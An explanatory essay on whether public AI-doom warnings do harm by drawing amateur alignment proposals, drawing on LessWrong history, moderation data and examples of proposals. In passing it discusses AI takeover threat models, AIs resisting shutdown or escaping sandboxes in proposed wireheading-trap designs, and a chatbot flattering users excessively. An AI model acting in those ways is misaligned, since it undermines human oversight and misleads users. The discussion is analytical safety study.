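# Does public talk of AI doom do harm by drawing in half-developed alignment ideas?

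## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Since the 2010s a small group of researchers and writers has told the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will probably, or quite possibly, kill or permanently disempower humanity. Not everyone who shares this fear thinks that publicising it helps. Some newcomers with no training or record in the field take the warnings seriously and try to solve the problem themselves. They often produce half-developed proposals, without working out how to build them or checking them against known objections. One worry is that public warnings, or "doom talk", attract enough of these proposals that the harm outweighs the good the warnings do.

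Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. Doom talk reaches many people.
2. Some of them respond by proposing ways to make AI safe.
3. Most of these proposals are weak.
4. Weak proposals do harm. They use up experts' attention, give false comfort or help to make AI systems more powerful.
5. This harm exceeds the value of the rare good idea and of everything else the warning achieves.

Any one of these five claims can be false even if the other four are true. A warning may circulate mostly among people who had already heard it. People who hear it for the first time might write to a legislator or tell their families, but not work on the technical problem. The proposals could be better than their reputation. Or they could be as bad as people say but do no harm because they go unread on a forum.

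Premise 5 is a comparison, and a line of arithmetic shows how much weight it carries. Suppose a warning draws *N* proposals, of which a share *p* are good. Let each good one be worth *V*, let each weak one do harm *h*, and let *B* stand for the warning's other benefits, such as a new law. The argument then needs

*N*(1 − *p*)*h* > *NpV* + *B*.

If one proposal in ten thousand is good, *V* has to be about ten thousand times *h* for the proposals to do more good than harm, leaving *B* aside. *V* could be that large, because the good idea might save everybody. But the harm can be just as unevenly spread, because a single bad scheme that persuades a company to switch on a dangerous system would outweigh any number of harmless ones. So the average proposal may matter much less than the best and worst ones, which people know least about.

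### What the words mean

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and is also the name of the research field that works on this. If a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for floors that look clean and pushes the dust under the rug, it has an alignment fault. Capabilities are what a system can do, regardless of what it is used for. A stronger motor improves the vacuum cleaner's capabilities, but also lets it push more dust under the rug.

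Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings of "alignment" in machine learning. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, so any shortfall in competence, even a weak motor, counts as misalignment. Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Talk of AI doom is about the third meaning, Takeover Avoidance, which concerns powerful future systems that pursue goals contrary to human interests and escape human control.

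The distinction matters for premise 4 because the same work can help under one meaning and do harm under another. Jha and colleagues give the example of reducing "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots make up. This is clear progress for someone who wants reliable or socially harmless systems, but unless particular countermeasures come with it, someone who fears takeover may object because it makes the system more competent. Two people can therefore agree on what a newcomer's proposal did and still disagree about whether it did harm.

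Differential progress means advancing protective technology faster than the dangerous technology it guards against. For example, a car maker might fit better brakes before fitting a faster engine. By the same principle, we can judge a public warning by whether it speeds up protective work more than it speeds up the building of powerful AI.

The last term is information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His everyday example is a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when they will be home. He also described an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk even though the idea is already public. An adversary faces a long search for the best way to do damage, and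 prominent discussion of the most dangerous possibilities shortens that search.

Bostrom's definition covers only part of the argument. It applies to the warning itself, if the warning is true, and to any working insight about AI that a newcomer publishes. Bostrom set aside the harms of false information, so the definition excludes a mistaken alignment scheme that falsely reassures people.

The same paper contains two early worries related to the one about doom talk. Bostrom acknowledged that efforts to think about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) could do more harm than good, because a person with a good idea will want to share it. He also observed that some topics attract crackpots, so able researchers may avoid those topics to protect their reputations, leaving the work undone. The five premises don't cover this harm from weak ideas, which affects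 society even if no expert ever reads the ideas. Bostrom listed possible harms without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of openness. He guessed that studying such risks tends on balance to reduce them, and added that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire.

### From a philosopher's book to a list of lethalities

The fear of machines taking control is much older than the publicity at issue; Jha and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing in 1951. In the 2010s it reached a larger audience. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. He argued that such a machine could gain decisive power over the future, that nearly any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off, and that people should therefore work out how to control it before they build it. The book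 found readers well beyond philosophy departments, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that summer, more than a year before he helped found OpenAI.

The discussion became more pessimistic in 2022. On 1 April Eliezer Yudkowsky posted "Death With Dignity" on LessWrong, the public web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of alignment. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to work on the problem. He now wrote that humanity was not going to solve it, but that people should still try to improve the odds of survival a little. Although the title was partly an April Fool's joke, he meant the pessimism seriously.

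He proposed measuring this "dignity" in log odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds adds one unit, so going from a 0.1% chance of survival to 0.2% adds about as much dignity as going from 50% to 67%. On this scale, a small contribution to a nearly hopeless cause is still worth making, which is encouraging for anyone wondering whether to try.

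But Yudkowsky also warned in the post against trying badly. He thought that harebrained schemes for saving the world were usually harmful, because their inventors dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, and because the schemes take resources from more realistic efforts. He reckoned that in a field this unforgiving, a plan that seems to its inventor to have a 40% chance of working has in practice no chance. One of the best-known pieces of doom talk therefore already contains premise 3 and much of premise 4.

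Two months later, Yudkowsky (2022) published a longer text, *AGI Ruin*, which listed 43 reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities that match or exceed a human's. He would have accepted a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought humanity was not on course to achieve even that with the techniques of the day. He thought most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. He argued that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, people would find out which ideas work, as they do in other sciences, but that a bad enough failure with AGI would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

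This list mainly reached people who already followed the subject, and they discussed it in detail. Long replies appeared on LessWrong within weeks, and members of DeepMind's alignment team published their opinions of the list's arguments in August 2022. A reassessment appeared on LessWrong as late as April 2026. Some newcomers also took the list as a reason to try working on alignment themselves.

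In the closing items of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gave such people little encouragement. Item 37 describes a familiar cycle in which a bright-eyed young scientist attacks a hard problem, ignores the cynical veterans, fails, and becomes a cynical veteran. The cycle breaks down when the first major failure kills everyone. In item 38 he wrote that a billion dollars put into the existing field would produce "mostly noise to drown out what little progress was being made elsewhere". He expected little good work from anyone who needed a persuasive argument to notice the danger, and he held that reading his list could not make someone a core alignment researcher. If he was right, a text like his would mostly recruit people who could not help, though he did not say that he should have kept quiet.

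### The argument in one place

About a week later, on 13 June 2022, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) drew the inference in *On AGI Ruin*, an item-by-item reply to the list. His reply to item 37 comes closer to the whole argument than any other single text.

thezvi began by defending young newcomers. In most fields, he thought, the veterans have run out of ideas and newcomers solve the problems, partly because they don't know how hard the problems are. When they fail, they waste some resources but do little real harm. AGI is different because a failure there could kill everyone. thezvi also described less extreme risks, presenting some of them as his model of Yudkowsky's view. Newcomers would do "fake" research that had no chance of solving the problem, and would get too little feedback from reality to learn to do better. On this view, most of what people believe is safety work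 is really capabilities work, so a newcomer who avoids the hard questions is far more likely to make AI more powerful than to find a breakthrough. Worse, newcomers might solve an easier problem that merely resembles alignment, believe they had solved the real one, and be willing to turn on an AGI.

He concluded from this that growing the field, or raising awareness in general, was "quite likely to be an actively bad idea". He made exceptions for efforts that bring in either people who understand what they are facing or people who try to stop or slow AGI instead of making it safe.

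Money can make things worse by the same logic. Paying 25 people $200,000 each might be worse than doing nothing, thezvi suggested, while spending the same $5 million on one promising genius who understood the difficulty might at least do no harm. But he raised a doubt about the genius, because the people best at figuring things out may also be the most likely to find good capabilities ideas and share them. He called this the real crux and said he did not know which side was right.

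This is a chain of reasoning by a writer who did not work in AI safety and who thought its premises were "probably" correct. He assumed that publicity reaches people and that some of them start doing research. He did not count newcomers' proposals or cite one that had done damage. He was also writing about a slightly different group from amateurs with their own proposals, since "growing the field" includes people who take paid jobs in it. The complaint about experts' attention is closer to Yudkowsky's remark about noise.

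Bad safety research also doesn't necessarily do net harm. If a recruit would otherwise have worked on capabilities, even useless alignment research slows AI down, unless it happens to advance capabilities faster than work intended to advance them, which is a demanding condition. The best reply is probably that useless work also affects later recruits. If most of a field is doing it, the next talented recruit may encounter nothing else.

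### The general public, 2023 to 2025

Yudkowsky took his case to general readers in March 2023, with an article in *TIME*. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He replied that six months was too short, since making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more. He argued that the world should halt large training runs indefinitely, and that states should enforce the halt even if that meant destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike. Within days, a reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing.

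In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so governments must prevent anyone from building one.

Some doom talk is less categorical. *lukeprog's quick takes* compares three versions of the claim. Yudkowsky's is that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Mowshowitz's adds "under anything like current conditions" and "probably". The third, which Yudkowsky associates with effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), is that the outcome is hard to predict but the chance of everyone dying is worryingly high. The milder wording may well leave a newcomer with more hope that a clever idea could change the outcome, though that is a guess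 about psychology.

The article and the book also differ from the texts of 2022 in that both call for a halt. People who try to bring one about fall under thezvi's second exception, so his argument applies much more strongly to publicity that recruits alignment researchers than to publicity that recruits voters. Some readers of a call to halt will still try to design a safe AI, however.

### Two other objections to doom talk

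People who dislike doom talk often object to it for a different reason. A common complaint is that talk of takeover draws attention and money away from harms that AI already does, such as biased predictive policing, faulty facial recognition and misinformation, which Jha and colleagues group under Social Judiciousness. That complaint would stand even if every newcomer's alignment proposal were excellent, because it is about which problem people look at. The five premises concern what happens once people look at takeover and try to help.

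Others say that doom talk is false. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in answer to critics who say their work will destroy the world. They complain that there is no standard argument to reply to, and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. Believers in doom have also cited chatbots that turned antisemitic or fed users' delusions as signs that AI systems have "alien drives". The three reply that such behaviour is rare and all too human, so it fits the opposite theory better.

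Someone can accept all five premises and entirely reject this objection. The argument about newcomers is most serious when the warnings are true. If AI systems pose no danger of takeover, a bad scheme for preventing one can still waste experts' time, but it can't contribute to a global catastrophe.

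## Does publicity about doom bring in more amateur proposals?

At least one person set out to solve alignment partly because of doom talk, and said so at the time. In April 2022, a reader commented under Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" that it had "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment", and encouraged everyone else to do the same. The reader also credited a technical report on how to make AI systems reveal what they know. The reader thought its alignment strategy was unworkable, and concluded from the two texts that nobody, including the experts, had any idea what to do.

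The same reader apparently planned to spend only four days on the problem, starting with a way to formalise human values, and expected it to remain a hobby because Europe had no organisations doing such work. Another commenter welcomed the plan and suggested other ways to help, such as tutoring on an introductory course or hosting dinners for two or three interested people. A second reader had also decided not to leave the problem to the experts, and thought catching up would just take time.

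Premise 2 is only that some people respond to doom talk with proposals, and this evidence suggests that a few at least intend to. But one commenter on the same post expected it to demotivate many readers and psychologically harm some of them. In another comment, someone described a brother who had decided not to worry about AGI at all, because Yudkowsky struck him as an alarmist with a "culty" air. People who react in these ways send in no proposals. To assess the argument, we need to know how many proposals a warning adds to those that would have come anyway, and we can't learn that from a handful of comments.

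Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, quoted a much bolder estimate from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, in its late-2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Wentworth wrote that he would not be surprised if "Death With Dignity" was the main reason a majority of the people who got into alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so. He based this on occasional conversations with newcomers, most of whom said something like they hadn't realised how dire things looked, or they had assumed MIRI was dealing with it.

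This is an informed guess, and the dates support it. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, so the chatbot can't be why people took up alignment that spring and summer. But Wentworth was talking about people who stayed long enough to meet him, which leaves out anyone who posted a scheme one evening and never came back. Surveys can miss the same people. Open Philanthropy, then a large funder of AI safety, surveyed about 200 people in 2020 and about 350 in 2023 on what had influenced their careers, but it invited mainly those whose work it thought most promising.

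### An invitation to post half-baked ideas

In June 2022, the month *AGI Ruin* was published, a LessWrong user opened a thread where people could ask basic questions about AGI safety without embarrassment. The same user then opened the *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread*. The user explained that they kept having ideas about AI safety but didn't have time to think them through, so they could either post them half-baked or not post them at all. They didn't want to spam the forum, guessed that other people had the same dilemma, and hoped that somebody might take up an idea that had merit.

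Zvi, presumably Zvi Mowshowitz, suggested the thread. Mowshowitz argued that month that raising awareness in general was probably a bad idea. The two positions are compatible, because if people are going to have half-developed ideas, it may be better to have them in one place.

The organiser did not mention *AGI Ruin* or any other warning as a reason. Contributors suggested everything from rewarding an AI for being predictable to aligning one with the wishes of a cat, and few of them explained what had prompted their ideas. One did start from the warnings, arguing that if the doomsayers were right, the best hope was that some UFOs were aliens who would step in. But a thread like this mostly shows that people had unposted ideas and would share them when invited. Someone could post an idea they had had two years earlier, and it would look like a response to that spring's pessimism.

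### The crowd of spring 2023

Ten months later, LessWrong had more newcomers than its moderators were comfortable with. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, an announcement from April 2023, described many new users who had come to discuss AI and had no particular attachment to the forum's standards of argument. It said this shift had been going on for a few years but had become much more extreme in the past few months. A moderator explained the announcement in the comments. New people were signing up, traffic had doubled in a year, and submissions had worsened, so the moderator was voting down many more posts than before. The moderator added that LessWrong doesn't get a link in "the Times" every week, though perhaps it would from now on. This probably refers to Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*.

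Most visitors to a forum never write anything, so doubled traffic does not mean doubled proposals. The closest thing to a count of proposals is a moderator's remark in the same discussion about a world where "a few dozen people" who had started thinking about AI two weeks earlier turn up every day to ask "why not just X?". Taken literally, that would be around a thousand people a month. But the moderator was arguing for stricter filtering, and the remark reads more like exasperation than an estimate.

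The team's lead was more measured in *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), a set of notes from the same month. One regular commented that they did not regularly notice beginners' questions on the site. The lead replied that it was "not overwhelming yet", but felt there was a real increase in users who shared ideas or asked questions that standard introductions already covered. The team had been debating whether its numbers would double by the end of the year or grow fivefold.

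If the site's activity did jump fivefold, the jump did not last. According to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, many of the site's figures peaked in 2023 and the spike was over by late 2024. Activity was then four to five times its 2017 level on almost all measures, but that growth took seven years.

Lightcone's two accounts of what caused the influx differ a little. In the April 2023 notes, the lead attributed it to AI's higher profile. LessWrong ranked well in search results and many other sites linked to it, and some people with old accounts were posting for the first time because the subject now felt urgent. The lead didn't name doom talk as a cause, though it may be part of why the subject felt urgent. In its 2024 appeal, Lightcone attributed the spike to the launch of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky's list of lethalities and his article in *TIME*, without saying how much each contributed.

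It would be difficult to separate the effect of doom publicity from the effect of new models. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March 2023. The open letter calling for a pause followed about a week later, and Yudkowsky's article a week after that. A monthly count of submissions would combine the effects of all three. A daily count would separate them a little better, but the new models also caused much of the publicity. The letter asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Yudkowsky was replying to the letter. So if ChatGPT and GPT-4 led people to join LessWrong and also led editors to look for someone to write about doom, sign-ups and doom talk would rise together even if neither affected the other.

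The worse mix of submissions also has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve doom. When LessWrong was obscure, people tended to find it through neighbouring blogs or machine learning research, and the lead thought these people were more likely to fit in. Once AI was in the news everywhere, the site drew from a much wider population. Average quality would probably fall after any surge of attention, even one caused by good news.

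The decline in 2024 is only weak evidence about which cause mattered most. Chatbots were still available and improving, so their existence alone can't explain the high numbers in 2023. That fits the view that publicity was a major cause. But the novelty of ChatGPT had also worn off by 2024, and Lightcone thought that the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded effective altruism, had reduced traffic.

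The one piece of evidence specifically about the *TIME* article counts against premise 2. While working through the backlog in April 2023, a moderator drafted notes on the common failings of new posts about AI. Some newcomers were trying to help with alignment, some argued poorly that alignment was doomed, and some said that the fear of AI was silly and that LessWrong was full of doomsday cultists. The moderator connected the last group with the article. The notes don't give the size of each group, but the article, the best-known piece of doom talk up to that time, seems to have brought in a noticeable number of people who wanted to argue with it. There is no similar report of people it moved to propose solutions.

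### When chatbots began to write the proposals

Doom talk reached far more people in 2025 than in 2022, so premise 1 is now fairly safe to assume. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control within a few years, appeared in April 2025 and was viewed more than nine million times by the end of the year. Its website had about five million unique visitors that year, compared with 4.2 million for all of LessWrong. Lightcone, which built the website, guessed that around 100 million people had read or watched something about the scenario, and the US vice president read it. Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September and became a bestseller.

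Submissions to LessWrong rose as well. Lightcone reported at the end of 2025 that the amount of new content had more than tripled. Publicity may have contributed to the rise, but so may chatbots, which now let anyone produce a long and fluent proposal in a minute. By April 2025 LessWrong had introduced a policy on AI-written text because of an "increasing number" of posts and comments that looked like the work of a language model.

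A line of arithmetic helps to separate the two influences:

submissions = visitors × submissions per visitor.

Publicity mainly increases the number of visitors, while easier writing mainly increases how much each visitor submits. Google Analytics showed almost twice as many visitors in 2025 as before, but Lightcone warned that AI agents browsing the web had inflated this figure and that the real increase was perhaps half as large, which would mean about 50% more visitors. If content tripled while visitors grew by 50%, the average visitor submitted twice as much. Even on the uncorrected figure, the average visitor submitted about 50% more. So a good part of the growth in content probably has nothing to do with how many people heard about the site.

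The effects of publicity and chatbots can't be fully separated. A frightening book might bring in visitors who are unusually eager to write, and chatbots also bring in visitors. Lightcone thought that language models were sending hundreds to thousands of people to LessWrong every day by recommending it as a place to discuss AI. At 1,000 a day, that would be 365,000 visits a year, which is sizeable compared with 4.2 million visitors.

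Some of those people submit a manuscript. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a complaint about similar posts on the effective altruism movement's forum, a user passed on a report from LessWrong's moderators. They said that chatbots often tell people with "AI psychosis", meaning delusions that develop in long conversations with a chatbot, to post their theories on LessWrong. The report is second-hand, but it fits Lightcone's own records. The number of posts Lightcone rejected each month jumped in March 2025, and it blamed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. *AI 2027* came out in April, too late to have caused the jump.

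Doom talk may still contribute indirectly. A chatbot presumably recommends LessWrong because so much of the writing about AI risk is there or links to it, and years of warnings contributed to that. If so, the warnings of 2022 could be part of the reason amateurs in 2025 send their proposals to LessWrong, even if a flattering chatbot persuaded them they had something to send.

By late 2025 a moderator said the site was getting about a dozen posts a day that an AI had obviously written, and linked to a partial list of twelve from the previous twelve hours. A user who looked through the public records in early 2026 found only about a dozen cases in six months where a moderator had rejected a post by hand as AI-written, while the site had accepted 507 posts in February alone. The two reports may be compatible, because the same user noted that software made the great majority of such rejections.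 If the moderator's rate still held that February, the site received about 340 obviously AI-written submissions that month, or about two for every three posts it accepted.

Nobody appears to have counted how many of these were alignment proposals. A theory of consciousness or a new physics would also count toward the dozen a day. LessWrong publishes a log of rejected posts with the reason for each, so someone could do the count, but they would have to open the posts because the reasons are too broad. One standard reason, which the moderators showed to users in *[New] Rejected Content Section*, is "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content". That could cover both a naive alignment proposal and a naive essay arguing that AI poses no threat. A dozen posts a day is about 4,400 a year, which would include about 440 alignment proposals if they made up a tenth of the posts, or 2,200 if they made up half.

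### What a clean test would need

The book published in September 2025 gives a better chance of answering this question than the events of 2023 did, because its publication date is known and its sales campaign did not depend on the launch of a particular chatbot. The natural test is to compare alignment proposals from before and after the book came out.

A count of amateur proposals would have to include rejected submissions, because the posts that appear on the site are a poor guide. In November 2025, for example, Lightcone ran a residency at which 41 writers had to publish something every day, and they produced 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Someone who compared November with August would find a large rise and might attribute the residency's posts to the book.

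Someone would then have to sort the submissions into alignment proposals and everything else, preferably without seeing the dates. They would also need a comparison group to remove the effect of chatbots. Amateur theories of physics might do, since chatbots make those easier to write too, while a book about AI doom gives nobody a reason to attempt one. If *A* is the number of alignment proposals in a month and *C* the number of physics theories, the effect of the book would be roughly

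(*A* after ÷ *A* before) ÷ (*C* after ÷ *C* before).

Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment proposals rose from 40 a month to 60, a factor of 1.5, while physics theories rose from 100 to 120, a factor of 1.2. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the book would have raised the number of proposals by about a quarter. This method assumes that chatbots inflate both kinds of writing equally, which may be wrong if they discuss AI more readily than physics.

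It would be easier for LessWrong to ask everyone who submits a first post what made them write it. Readers of "Death With Dignity" volunteered that information in 2022, and it remains the most direct evidence there is. Even a good survey of LessWrong would miss the proposals that people send straight to researchers or post elsewhere.

No such comparison seems to exist for the book, *AI 2027* or the *TIME* article. Lightcone published monthly totals of rejected posts for 2025 and remarked on only one jump, in March. That is mild evidence against a large effect from the book, but a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed in those totals. If one in ten thousand of the five million visitors to *AI 2027* had written an alignment proposal, that would have produced 500 proposals, or about ten a week over a year. By the end of 2025, LessWrong was receiving about eighty obviously AI-written posts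 a week.

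## Why do newcomers' proposals repeat and fail, and what do they cost?

The best-known complaint about the quality of newcomers' ideas comes from John Wentworth, who spent the summer of 2022 training about a dozen aspiring alignment researchers. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022), he said that people's first idea depends largely on their background. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest training an AI to help align AI, for example by interpreting another system's inner workings, looking for faults in its plans or helping design an aligned successor.

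People who know fewer of the standard arguments tend to suggest training an AI on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none are left. More theoretically minded people often reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. Wentworth's first idea was a variant of this.

He thought most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work. He presented these figures as his own impressions and said the five-year one came from "very limited data". A training course could check the 75% figure by asking applicants to write down their best idea before the teaching starts, but nobody seems to have published such a count. So the evidence for premise 3, that most proposals are weak, is mainly the testimony of people who have read many of them.

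### Why repetition matters to funders

Wentworth argued that bets on alignment researchers are not independent. He was answering people who wanted to fund almost everyone who wished to try alignment research. They reasoned, as venture capitalists do, that the best few researchers produce more than all the others combined and that funders can't tell in advance who they will be, so funders should place many independent bets.

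Suppose a funder pays 100 newcomers to pursue ideas that each have a 1% chance of working. If the ideas are all different and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If 75 of the newcomers have the same idea and the other 25 each have a different one, the funder has paid 100 people to pursue only 26 ideas, and the chance that at least one works falls to 1 − 0.99²⁶, or about 23%.

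This arithmetic assumes that an idea's success doesn't depend on how many people pursue it, but some ideas need a lot of people. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that the popular suggestions weren't crazy or bad at all. He would tell a newcomer that they were "entire research topics unto themselves" and that nobody yet knew how to make any of them work. On that view, 75 people with the same idea might be the start of a research team.

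Leading laboratories have since made the most common "bad idea" a main part of their safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to try to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and several companies now use AI systems to test and monitor other AI systems. Training on human feedback was adopted even faster. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, released less than three months after Wentworth's post.

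Wentworth may still be right to doubt that these ideas would make a very powerful AI safe, since companies can adopt a method for lack of a better one. But anyone who dismissed all such proposals as naive in 2022 would have dismissed a programme that some of the best-funded laboratories later pursued. The typical newcomer's proposal lacks the years of work that would show whether the idea can succeed, and the idea's popularity is little evidence either way.

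### An expensive rock and a wish in English

LessWrong's moderators have seen more of these proposals than almost anyone. One of them, Raemon, drafted notes on common failings under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, including two entries for people trying to help with alignment.

One such proposal is to make the AI do nothing, which Raemon called "a very expensive rock". An AI that does nothing is safe, but it doesn't make the world any safer, because other people will go on building AIs that do things. A contributor to the *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* proposed something similar, an AI that regularly flips a coin to decide whether to delete a random half of its necessary parts. A company that wanted a useful product would not build this AI.

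The other is to state in English what the AI should do without explaining how to make it do that. Raemon objected that nobody knew how to point an AI reliably at any goal, and that a simple English sentence contains many hidden assumptions. In the same thread, someone suggested adding billions of words about love and kindness to an AI's training data, with most of humanity contributing essays. Another contributor asked what the training would reward, because a careless choice might produce a machine that forces people to hug. The proposer asked whether there had to be a reward.

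Raemon was less sure about the first objection and noted that another researcher, Mark Xu, might disagree with part of it. The claim that "we can't point an AI at anything" is also too strong now, because chatbots follow English instructions well enough for most everyday purposes. But a chatbot's success at drafting a letter is limited evidence about how a much more powerful system would interpret "be kind".

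Wentworth thought newcomers make a mistake when someone points out a case in which their scheme would fail and they reply that the case is unlikely. Wentworth argued that the case is usually one example of a whole class of failures. AGI is new, so there will be surprises, and on this argument a scheme that any surprise can break is certain to fail in practice. Other commenters thought that experts use this kind of reasoning to reject good ideas too soon.

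*We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions*, another LessWrong post, contains both a proposal that amounts to a wish in English and an example of repetition. Its author proposed an AI that treats humans as it would want a more powerful agent to treat it. Even an AI that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips might then leave people alone. After some criticism, the author saw that an AI can't know how a much cleverer agent would think without being that clever itself. Without a way to predict that agent's thinking, the proposal was only a general moral rule, and the author still had no way to put morals into a machine. A commenter then mentioned having posted their own "Golden AI Rule" a few days earlier.

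### The wireheading trap

One idea from the 2022 thread was better than most, and its contributor looked for problems with it. An AI is "wireheading" if it finds an easy way to get an enormous reward that has little to do with its task. A cleaning robot would be wireheading if it edited its own score instead of cleaning. Researchers usually regard this as a fault, but the contributor wanted to use it as a safety device.

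A wireheading trap is an action that is very hard for an AI until it reaches a dangerous level of capability, and very easy after that. The action brings the AI far more reward than anything else it could do, and has little effect on the world. The contributor's example was carving a childish insult about someone called Bill into Mount Everest in letters ten metres high. A chatbot that can only send text could not do this. An AI with advanced nanotechnology could do it easily, and would have no reason to destroy humanity because the carving would bring a much bigger reward, so the AI would in effect switch itself off by becoming dangerous.

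Another contributor suggested a simpler trap, in which engineers keep the AI's reward score on a deliberately insecure computer next to it. Once the AI was clever enough to break in, it would set its score to infinity and change the clock so that it believed infinite time had passed. It would then stop, because no further action could improve on that.

The inventor of the Everest trap saw that the size of the reward was a problem. If the reward is too attractive, a weak AI will waste all its time on hopeless attempts to reach the mountain. A little algebra shows how serious this is. Let the AI's ordinary task be worth *T* to it, the trap *W*, and the best thing it could do with dangerous powers *D*. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt at the trap succeeds while the AI is still weak, and *q* the chance once it is dangerous. If we ignore how long each option takes, the weak AI keeps working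 only if *pW* < *T*, and the dangerous AI chooses the trap only if *qW* > *D*. Some value of *W* satisfies both conditions only if

*q* ÷ *p* > *D* ÷ *T*.

If dangerous powers would let the AI get a million times the reward of its ordinary task, the trap has to become more than a million times easier when the AI crosses the threshold. That is hard to achieve if AI systems improve gradually. An infinite reward fails completely, because even a tiny chance of getting it is worth more than any ordinary task.

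The inventor also worried that the AI might kill everyone to prevent them from stopping it. Commenters added that the danger continues after it succeeds, because an AI whose goal is for the insult to be on the mountain has a reason to get rid of anyone who might erase it.

One commenter tried to fix this by rewarding an action instead of a state of the world. The AI would carve the letters and then shut down, so it would no longer be running to guard them. The commenter admitted that a weak AI might still waste time on the trap, and proposed that the AI ignore the trap unless the carving was easy, while believing that it would ignore it forever. Without that belief, the AI would foresee abandoning its current work for the mountain, and might avoid ever getting into that position. The commenter did not know how to make an AI reliably believe something false about itself.

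The basic idea was not new. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already described an agent with an incentive to destroy itself once it became competent enough, which might prevent runaway self-improvement. Unlike other tripwires, this one would not require anyone to specify in advance what the AI must not do. But the paper acknowledged that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself was a significant design challenge.

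Researchers are still working on versions of it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes an AI whose main goal is to reach its own off switch and whose second goal is to help people through a restricted interface. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated software environment, which engineers deliberately make weak so that any nearly dangerous capability should let the AI break out and switch itself off. This only works if the AI shuts down before it can gather dangerous power. An AI that can't reach the switch may gather power to get there.

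Training could also go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose final goal is to shut down. If the agent starts to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, it may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting the rewards for those steps.

So the 2022 contributor had partly repeated a six-year-old idea, and had found several of its problems independently but not solved them. Four years later, a related idea was still worth a paper. The word "weak" in premise 3 has to cover both unfinished proposals like this one and hopeless ones, and someone reading quickly may not be able to tell them apart.

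### What it costs to say no

Nobody could give every submission that much thought. The LessWrong moderator who reported about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day said that the team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, or about 25 to 75 seconds each. The moderator said it would take "many hours" to read them properly and work out which had any merit.

If a proper evaluation takes an hour, evaluating a dozen ideas a day would take about 4,400 hours a year, which is more than two full-time jobs. Skimming them takes between 30 and 90 hours a year. Filtering takes so little time because the moderators don't evaluate most of the ideas.

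The full queue is longer than a dozen users. Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that there were about 30 users to process on a typical morning, and often 60 when the team had put the job off. At the same speed, 30 would take between 12 and 38 minutes. The work is tedious, but it is a small burden for a site with paid staff.

However, each submission may be taking longer to review. In 2025 many of the rejected posts described how a chatbot had "awakened", and moderators could recognise them quickly. By early 2026 Raemon was seeing fewer of those and more reports of experiments that the writer and ChatGPT had run on the inner workings of AI models. These posts sounded plausible at a glance but seldom explained why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether the work in a couple of them was legitimate. If two moderators spend half an hour each on such a case,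 they use as much time as skimming the obvious ones takes over 4 to 12 days.

Most of this burden falls on moderators. Established researchers can ignore a bad forum post, and often do. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Conjecture, an alignment company in London, said that newcomers who start on their own have trouble getting any feedback, and that even established researchers get little on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work. The main way to get feedback is to ask other researchers, and newcomers usually don't know any. This counts against the claim in premise 4 that weak proposals use up experts' attention, at least for proposals on public forums. Unsolicited emails may take up more of experts' time, but there seems to be no good estimate of how much.

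Other publications have the same problem without any doom talk. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting submissions in 2023 because so many came from chatbots. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) describes similar floods at newspapers and academic journals, all of which had relied on the difficulty of writing to limit submissions.

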